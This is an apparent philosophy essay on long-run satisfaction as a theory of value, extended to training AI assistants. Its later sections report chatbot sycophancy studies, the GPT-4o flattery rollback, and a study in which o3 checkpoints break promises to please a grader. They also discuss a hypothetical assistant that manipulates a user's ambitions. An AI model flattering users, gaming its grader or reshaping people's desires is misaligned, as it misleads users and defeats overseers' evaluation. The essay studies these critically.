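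Experienced judges would not settle every case. Hume allows for differences of temperament that are nobody's fault. A man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for calling him wrong at any age. If people prefer mild or musky strawberries for reasons like these, even perfect judges will disagree.

### What two people disagree about

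Suppose Anna says the musky strawberry is good and Ben says it is not. What they disagree about depends on whose satisfaction they mean.

If each is talking about their own satisfaction, Anna means that the strawberry satisfies her, and Ben means that it does not satisfy him. Both can be right, so they have nothing to argue about. Either could still be mistaken, for instance if Ben tasted the fruit just after brushing his teeth. But this reading does not explain why Ben said "No, it isn't" instead of "I don't like it".

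If they are talking about the average person, they do contradict each other, and a panel could tell them who is right. But Anna would then have to take back her remark if she learned that most people get no satisfaction from musky strawberries. She is more likely to say that most people don't recognize a good strawberry when they taste one.

Her reply makes sense if "good" refers to what experienced judges enjoy. But then if Ben learned that the judges agree with Anna, he would have to say that it is a good strawberry and that he cannot stand it. People say such things about opera and expensive wine. It sounds odd about strawberries, perhaps because few people think that eating them takes skill.

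Quinton could reply that whose satisfaction counts depends on the situation. Anna may have the family in mind at breakfast, the other customers at a greengrocer's, and people who know about fruit at a village show. Ziff and Mackie similarly explained "good" in terms of requirements that depend on the situation. This reply makes the account more plausible, but it also means that "good strawberry" does not stand for a single capacity.

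Anna and Ben may agree about all the facts, including exactly who enjoys which strawberries, and still argue about which ones are good to buy for a party. Hare would say that they disagree about what to choose, and that no further fact about satisfaction could settle the disagreement. Quinton could answer that they agree about the strawberries and disagree about which guests to please. This is a natural way to describe the argument, but it concedes that deciding whose satisfaction counts can be a choice rather than a discovery.

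### A lifelong supply of a drug

Even when only one person's satisfaction is at stake, we have to decide how to count it over time. Looking further ahead helps us judge a strawberry that tastes wonderful but makes us ill the next day. It does not help in a case Parfit (1984) describes in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug and promises you all you need of it for life. You will then wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes very painful if you do not fulfil it within an hour, but with this supply you always will. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and otherwise your life will go on as before.

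Most of us would refuse, and would regret the addiction if he injected us anyway. But the regret might be much weaker than the craving. Suppose we count 10 units for each morning's fulfilled craving and −2 for each day's regret. The addiction is then worth 8 units a day, and its total value grows with the period we consider, from 2,920 units over one year to 116,800 over forty.

This happens only if "satisfaction" means the fulfilment of a desire. If it means a feeling, the injections are worth nothing because you feel nothing when you get them, and the regret makes you slightly worse off. Quinton could escape the problem by insisting on felt satisfaction, but that would give him more trouble with Nozick's experience machine. He also tied happiness to our deeper and more persistent desires, and a desire that returns every morning for forty years is among the most persistent.

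Parfit rejects ignoring every desire that the person would rather not have. Someone in great pain strongly desires not to be in that state and would also rather not have that desire, but it would be absurd to ignore it. Parfit prefers to count only what he calls global preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. You would prefer a life without the addiction, and since you took the morning cravings into account when you formed this preference, we should not count them again.

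Quinton has reasons to accept this solution. In his lecture, he says that prudence aims at the largest possible system of "harmonious satisfactions", and an addict's craving is out of harmony with his wish to be rid of it. Quinton also denies that the value of hearing a symphony is ordinarily the sum of the values of its moments. Parfit gives an example that suggests the same about lives, in which you can have either fifty superb years or an endless life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If a superb year is worth 100 units and a barely good one is worth 1, the endless life has the greater total after 5,000 years. Parfit does not believe it would be the better life, and expects he would prefer the fifty years.

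So we solve the addiction case by changing what "in the long run" means. We ask what someone would prefer when considering her life as a whole, instead of adding up her satisfaction over many years. This is a good question only if her preferences are a reliable guide to what is good for her.

### Learning to want little

People often adjust their wants to what they can get. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* reports the philosopher Jon Elster's objection that preferences formed in this way are not autonomous, and defends such preferences against him and other critics. If the fox likes only what he can reach, the fact that he does not want the grapes cannot justify keeping them from him.

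The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with poverty. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his remark that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter can still be very happy if he has learned "to take pleasure in small mercies". If we judged how well he was living by how satisfied he felt, we might conclude that he needed little help. Measuring his satisfaction over a longer period would not correct the mistake, since he would only have more time to get used to his situation. Asking about his global preferences might not help either, because he may also have lowered his idea of what a good life is.

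Quinton's best answer is to ask what would satisfy the man most, whether he realises it or not. A hungry man who is content with one bowl of rice would probably get much more satisfaction from having enough to eat. If someone offered him a second bowl, he might well accept it at once, which would suggest that he had stopped expecting more food but not stopped wanting it. The townspeople who have only ever eaten watery strawberries don't need pity, but they are in a similar position.

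But some people may have adapted so completely that better conditions would hardly change how they feel. Suppose a woman with no schooling and no say in how she lives gets 6 units of satisfaction a year. If she gained an education and her freedom, she would get 8 units in the first year, then get used to them and go back to 6. The change would raise her total from 12 to 14 over two years, but only from 240 to 242, less than 1%, over forty. The improvement looks trivial over the longer period, but Sen would say that she had been badly off all along.

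Asking whether she regrets the life she has would not help. Parfit points out that if you never regret staying at home to read *King Lear*, this does not show that your evening was better than a party would have been, because you might never have regretted the party either. He suggests comparing how strongly you would have preferred each evening if you had chosen it. That works for the evening, but the woman might be equally glad of either life.

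Quinton could not simply ignore satisfactions that result from adapting. A singer who loses her voice may take up gardening and come to love it, and nobody thinks her pleasure is worth less because she would rather have gone on singing. The uneducated woman seems different because she lacks things that everyone ought to have. If Quinton said this, he would need to show that education and freedom matter because of the satisfaction they give, and they would give her very little.

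### Cruel satisfactions

If a torturer enjoys his work, does his satisfaction make the torture good to any degree? Someone who adds up satisfaction will usually reply that the victim's suffering outweighs the torturer's satisfaction. If the torturer gains 10 units and the victim loses 100, the total is −90, so the torture is very bad.

This depends on how many people are watching. Once eleven people get 10 units each from the spectacle, the total is positive. We can also count later effects, since spectators may be cruel to their families and everyone else may fear becoming the next victim. But over a longer period, more people could also watch a recording. The obligation not to harm others in Quinton's account would forbid the spectacle anyway, but it leaves open whether the torturer's enjoyment has any value.

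Quinton could also say that the torture is good only for the torturer and not good without qualification, just as the woman in his example would be a good wife only for Smith. But many people would deny that it is good even for the torturer. Parfit imagines someone who knows all the alternatives and would most prefer a life of secretly causing as much pain as he can. If what is best for people is what they would prefer when they know the facts, this is the best life for him. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick avoided this sort of conclusion by requiring that a person's desires be in harmony with reason. Quinton cannot exclude cruelty in this way, because he explains what it is rational for a person to want in terms of what would satisfy that person.

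Quinton could argue that a cruel person's desire has no place in a harmonious system of satisfactions, because its object includes other people's suffering. He also thought that everyone except a few "psychological monsters" cares directly about somebody else's well-being, so a life of cruelty would frustrate most people's other desires.

These replies all rely on the harm cruelty does. To find out whether cruel enjoyment is bad in itself, we have to imagine it without the harm. Suppose a man loves a film that he wrongly believes shows real torture. Nobody was harmed in making it, and he will never hurt anyone himself. Another man makes the same mistake and is horrified. On the satisfaction account, the first man had a good evening and the second a bad one, and no victim's suffering outweighs the enjoyment. Most people would probably think better of the second man, and some would say that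 the first man's enjoyment had no value at all.

Some theories of value can explain this. Parfit mentions theories on which certain things are good or bad for people whatever they want, and he lists sadistic pleasure among the things that might be bad. Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) gives examples of claims about value, including that pleasure is good and that vice is evil. Someone who accepted both could say that the first man's enjoyment was good as pleasure but evil as cruelty, and bad overall if the cruelty mattered more. People who think the enjoyment should not count at all would deny that it was good even as pleasure.

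Quinton cannot solve this problem by appealing to experienced judges. Hume thought a poem was disfigured if it described vicious behaviour without any sign of disapproval, and he said he could never enjoy such a poem, however much he excused the poet. His judges would presumably not enjoy the film either. They would recoil from it because they already thought cruelty was wrong, so their reaction cannot be what makes cruelty bad.

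Quinton would have to explain their reaction by the harm that cruelty normally does. He could say that we are right to teach people to be horrified by torture, since people who feel this horror are less likely to hurt anyone. He could add that the same horror makes us overlook the small amount of good in one deluded man's harmless evening. Someone who is sure that the evening had no good in it can still agree with Quinton that nothing has value unless it can satisfy somebody, but can't agree that satisfying somebody is always enough.

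## Satisfaction as the aim of an agent or AI system

Quinton did not apply his account of value to artificial agents, so the following application is a reconstruction. If good things are the ones that give satisfaction in the long run, we might tell an AI system to do whatever gives people satisfaction in the long run.

Developers would have to turn this instruction into a score. They train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot produces responses, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. So a chatbot's behaviour depends on what the score measures, and developers could defend several scores as measures of satisfaction.

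Suppose Clara wants to leave her job and spend her savings on a café that serves fresh strawberry desserts all year. Her plan assumes that strawberries cost as little in January as in June. She shows it to a chatbot and asks for feedback.

| Target | What counts as success | Likely reply to Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Her rating now | She presses the thumbs-up button | Praise for the idea |
| Her present preferences | She gets what she now wants | Help with the lease and the loan |
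| Her satisfaction over time | She is more satisfied over the coming years | Whatever leads to this, perhaps a warning about winter prices |
| A standard for good assistants | A good adviser would have given the same reply | A warning about winter prices, and help with whatever she decides |

If the plan were sound, honest praise would do well by all four. But the plan is weak, so the reply Clara would most enjoy reading could lead her to lose her savings.

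### Ratings and flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the sycophancy also included validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

OpenAI scores responses on several things, including whether they are correct and safe and whether users like them. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The company could not say how much the ratings contributed.

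OpenAI's checks before the launch did not catch the problem. The model did well on prepared tests, none of which measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied flattery in 11 models. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the forum had judged the writer to be at fault. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

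They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those whose chatbot flattered them rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. Yet in both experiments people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, and they were 13% more inclined to use the model again.

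For the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people, who were told either that a person had written the reply or that an AI had. Which they were told made no significant difference to how far flattery changed their view of the quarrel.

In the live conversations, the chatbot that did not flatter had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so some of the difference between it and the flattering chatbot may be due to its criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also included a neutral chatbot. They had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with each of the three kinds, without labels, and then choose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it tended to say that it understood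 them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

People do not always prefer a more flattering chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Each person said which way they were leaning and then, in most cases, discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot flattered people by the researchers' measures, and its replies contained 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings on average, apparently because its replies also included points they had not considered. A second chatbot, instructed to flatter more, did not have this effect, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable.

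The kind of question may explain the different results. People discussing a quarrel may want someone on their side, whereas people deciding how to invest have less pride at stake and more to gain from information. Clara's request has elements of both, since the price of strawberries in January is a plain fact but the café is her dream. We cannot be sure that she would rate the flattering reply higher, but a chatbot trained on ratings would flatter her if people like her usually rated flattering replies higher.

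### Inferring what someone wants

A developer might try to consider Clara's preferences rather than just her rating. She wants to open the café, but she also wants it to succeed, and she would probably rather hear about a fatal flaw now than discover it in January. A chatbot that aims to fulfill her desires has to work out what they are and which matter most to her.

Developers usually infer preferences from choices. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common way of doing this, which assumes that people tend to choose what they value more but sometimes slip. If a person chooses between replies A and B, the probability that she picks A is

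P(A) = e^(βU(A)) / (e^(βU(A)) + e^(βU(B)))

Here U(A) and U(B) are the values of the replies to her, and β measures how reliably she chooses the better one. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1 and A is worth one unit more to her than B, she picks A about 73% of the time, and if β is 3, about 95%. Developers observe which replies people pick and use those choices to estimate how much people value each reply.

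The calculation allows for random slips but not for mistakes people make regularly. If most people choose praise and later regret it, the calculation still assigns praise a higher value for them. Developers could try to estimate people's biases along with their preferences, but they cannot tell the two apart from choices alone. Tan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd hypothesis that people consistently choose what they want least.

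Quinton would have expected trouble here, since he thought people can be wrong about the value of what they want. One remedy is to aim at what Clara would prefer if she were better informed. If she knew January prices, she would probably want to change the menu before signing a lease, so the chatbot should tell her about them. This remedy works well when preferences rest on a false belief, but it is less helpful when the preferences themselves change, as Clara's may over the years she runs her café.

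### Why the long run is hard to train on

OpenAI's first response to the flattery was close to Quinton's account. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". But evidence of long-term satisfaction can arrive too late to use. Clara's café might take three years to fail, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. The chatbot that advised Clara would have been replaced long before she could report how things had turned out.

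Her report would also be hard to interpret. The café might have failed because of a rent increase, or succeeded because a rival closed, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently. Researchers can instead randomly assign many people to different chatbots and compare the groups, but such experiments are slow to run and usually cover a short period. Ibrahim and colleagues ran one for three weeks with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned chatbot in 12 sessions. People with the flattering chatbot felt better after each conversation than people with the neutral one, but they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers found no difference in general mood between the two groups.

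*Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes two surveys, about a year apart, of people who used Character.AI, a service offering conversations with artificial characters. It reports that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted their results for this dropout, but they had not assigned anyone to use a chatbot, so people whose lives were already getting worse may have turned to one for company.

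A developer who cannot wait for the evidence has to predict it. She could train a second system to estimate, from a conversation, how satisfied the person will be in three years, and score the chatbot by its estimates. The chatbot would then aim for high estimates, which might be wrong in ways that nobody discovers for three years.

The other difficulty is that an agent can raise people's satisfaction by changing what satisfies them, and better predictions would not remove it. Suppose the chatbot can predict perfectly how each of three courses of action would turn out for Clara. The numbers are invented and follow the formula we reconstructed from Quinton.

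- If it praises the plan, she gains 2 units of pleasure now. She then opens the café unchanged, with a one-in-five chance of success, worth 100, and a four-in-five chance of failure, worth −50. The total is 2 + 20 − 40 = −18.
- If it warns her about the prices, she loses 1 unit to disappointment. She changes the menu and has an even chance of success or failure. The total is −1 + 50 − 25 = 24.
- If it spends the next few months gently discouraging her ambitions, she forgets about the café and becomes contented with her job. The total is 30.

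An agent that aims at the largest total satisfaction will choose to discourage her. It can do this without telling her anything false, and in three years she may say sincerely that she is glad she stayed. This is like people adapting to poverty, except that the agent caused the adaptation on purpose. The agent could also do the opposite and create a craving that only it can fulfil, like the supplier in Parfit's story about the addictive drug.

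Quinton's best answer to the problem of adapted desires was to ask what would satisfy Clara most, but this does not help if being content with her job really would satisfy her most. We also cannot simply forbid the chatbot to influence what she wants, because a friend who warns her about winter prices does that too, as does a teacher who gets her interested in botany. Tan and colleagues say that we need to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes, but that it is not obvious how. Giving priority to her current desires would tie her to them even if she later had good reasons to give them up.

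### Learning to please the grader

Even if a developer found a score that correctly measured long-run satisfaction, training might produce a chatbot that aims at the score itself. This is hard to detect, because whenever helpful replies score highest, a chatbot that aims for a high score will give the same replies as one that aims to help Clara. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

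Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model tries to do what the grader rewards, the two copies should behave differently.

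They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. With an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed it rewarded honesty did so 24% of the time. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

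The late version also broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before the extra training, so the documents about task completion hardly changed its behaviour. The big change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. Similarly, in 14 sets of tests on programming style, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, while their choices between users and developers changed comparatively little.

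The public never used these unfinished models, but they show why good behaviour in training is weak evidence about a chatbot's aim. A late version that believed graders rewarded candour might well have told Clara the truth about her plan. If it came to believe they rewarded praise, or that nobody was checking, its reply might have changed even though her interests had not. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more training examples may not fix this, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will score well on those too.

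A similar problem arises at village shows. A judge who wants delicious strawberries but gives prizes for size will get large ones. He can judge by taste instead, but if the growers care only about prizes, they will still be growing strawberries to suit him, and other people will enjoy them only to the extent that they share his taste.

### A standard for assistants

Tan and colleagues think it is a mistake to make anyone's preferences the target. They would judge an AI system by the standards for its role, just as we judge a strawberry as a strawberry. A system that only plans routes should meet the standards for route-planning, and a general assistant like Clara's chatbot should meet those for a good assistant.

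They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, and revise them when those change, so preferences are not basic. Clara may want the café because she values being independent. An assistant that understands this can suggest selling preserves at a market, an option she has no preference about because she has never considered it. An assistant that used only her preferences would have no reason to favour this over any other idea she had not thought of.

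They also argue that developers already train chatbots to meet standards, although the developers describe it as learning preferences. The people whom developers pay to compare responses usually say which one follows the instructions better, or is more truthful or less harmful, rather than which one they would enjoy. They are grading the response as a response, much as a packer grades strawberries she doesn't intend to eat.

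Tan and colleagues suggest a standard that a good assistant might meet. It does not assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It pays attention to the values behind a request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also takes other people into account, so it might refuse to help someone cause harm. By this standard, the chatbot should tell Clara about the winter prices, find out how much risk she is willing to take, and leave the decision to her. Discouraging her for months would be bad assistance, even if she became contented.

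There is a good case for keeping to preferences all the same. Part of it comes from Hare, whose later theory tells us to give other people's preferences the weight of our own. Tan and colleagues mention *Moral Thinking* as one source of the appeal of adding up preferences, but say that AI researchers more often rely on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, are consistent enough for us to represent them with numbers, and that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely to happen. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers x to y, the system does too. Then the system must rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

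U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

U₁(x) is the value of outcome x to the first person, w₁ is the weight given to her preferences, and so on for everyone else. This weighted sum is like the sum in the satisfaction account, with preferences in place of satisfaction. The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who did not know which person she would turn out to be should give each possibility the same probability.

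Tan and colleagues reject the first assumption. Clara may be unable to rank a safe job against a risky café without thinking them equally good. If so, no single set of numbers represents her preferences. They also doubt that we can compare the strength of different people's preferences without a further value judgement. This doubt is a more general form of Quinton's complaint that pleasures have no common unit.

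A defender of preferences can ask where the standard for a good assistant comes from. Some people want an adviser who finds every fault, and others want encouragement. If the developer decides between them, Clara gets the developer's idea of good advice. Tan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake negotiate the standards, but presumably people would negotiate based on what they want. Standards can also remain in place after they stop serving their purpose, like a rule that show strawberries must be conical.

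Quinton could accept the standard and still explain it by satisfaction. We want advisers to be candid because people with candid advisers usually manage their lives better, so candour has derivative value. On this view, a developer should train the chatbot to be candid and not to calculate Clara's satisfaction, because it would calculate badly and might manipulate her. This plausibly explains why the standard includes candour. It explains the objection to manipulation less convincingly, since most people would object to the chatbot's discouraging Clara even if its calculation was right.

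### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Satisfaction is not among them. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and it requires models to understand what people intend and value instead of following instructions literally.

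Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the document in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as regular hours, but it should make these assumptions visible so that the person can correct them. The document also lets users ask a model to take a particular point of view, but the model should not flatter them by adopting one just because they seem to want to hear it. OpenAI still treats users' feedback as evidence of how they like a model to write.

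For Clara, these values mostly support the reply that Tan and colleagues would recommend. The chatbot should recognise that she intends to run a successful café, be honest about the prices and leave the choice to her. But the values can conflict. If she says that she has already signed the lease and only wants help with the menu, faithfulness to her request may favour helping only with that, while care may favour mentioning the prices anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the five values often conflict. He complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with hard cases, but he approves of its advice to check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

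Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a written constitution for the same purpose. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. If he is right, the companies disagree about how to describe a good assistant, but neither simply tells its models to produce as much satisfaction as possible.

A developer can state an aim without achieving it. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery in April 2025, when OpenAI released the update that flattered people. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new version, and says it is exploring training methods to help them learn its principles. Unless those methods avoid the problem that Højmark and colleagues found, a model may learn only that graders reward replies that look faithful and honest.

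### From measuring satisfaction to pursuing it

Hare held that no command follows from facts alone. People who build an agent have to supply the command separately. Suppose a developer had an instrument that measured everyone's long-run satisfaction perfectly. She could use it to train one system to raise the readings, another to lower them, and a third only to forecast them. All three could hold the same accurate beliefs about what would satisfy Clara, but they would differ in what the developer had trained them to do with those beliefs.

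Quinton could say that this is a fact about machines. A person who learns that she would enjoy something has a reason to pursue it, even if a forecasting program does not act on its forecasts. But the developer is a person, and the instrument does not make her decisions. She must choose whether to count felt satisfaction or fulfilled desires, and how to weigh Clara's satisfaction against that of the bank that lends her money. Even if satisfaction always provides a reason, she must still decide whether other reasons are stronger.

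The plan to talk Clara out of her ambitions illustrates Hare's point better than OpenAI's mistake in 2025 does. In Clara's case the measurement is correct, and the developer can accept that discouraging her would satisfy her most and still forbid the chatbot to do it. OpenAI took people's first reactions as a sign that the update was good for them. Quinton's account easily explains this error, since a better measure of people's later satisfaction might have prevented it.

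Quinton would not have to disagree with her. He denied that we must always do whatever produces the most satisfaction, and he held that we are obliged not to deceive people. He could extend this obligation to manipulation that involves no lies, though he would have to say what harm it does to someone who ends up contented. So even if his account of value is true, the instruction to produce as much satisfaction as possible does not follow from it. He and Hare agree that such an instruction also needs a judgement about what we ought to do.
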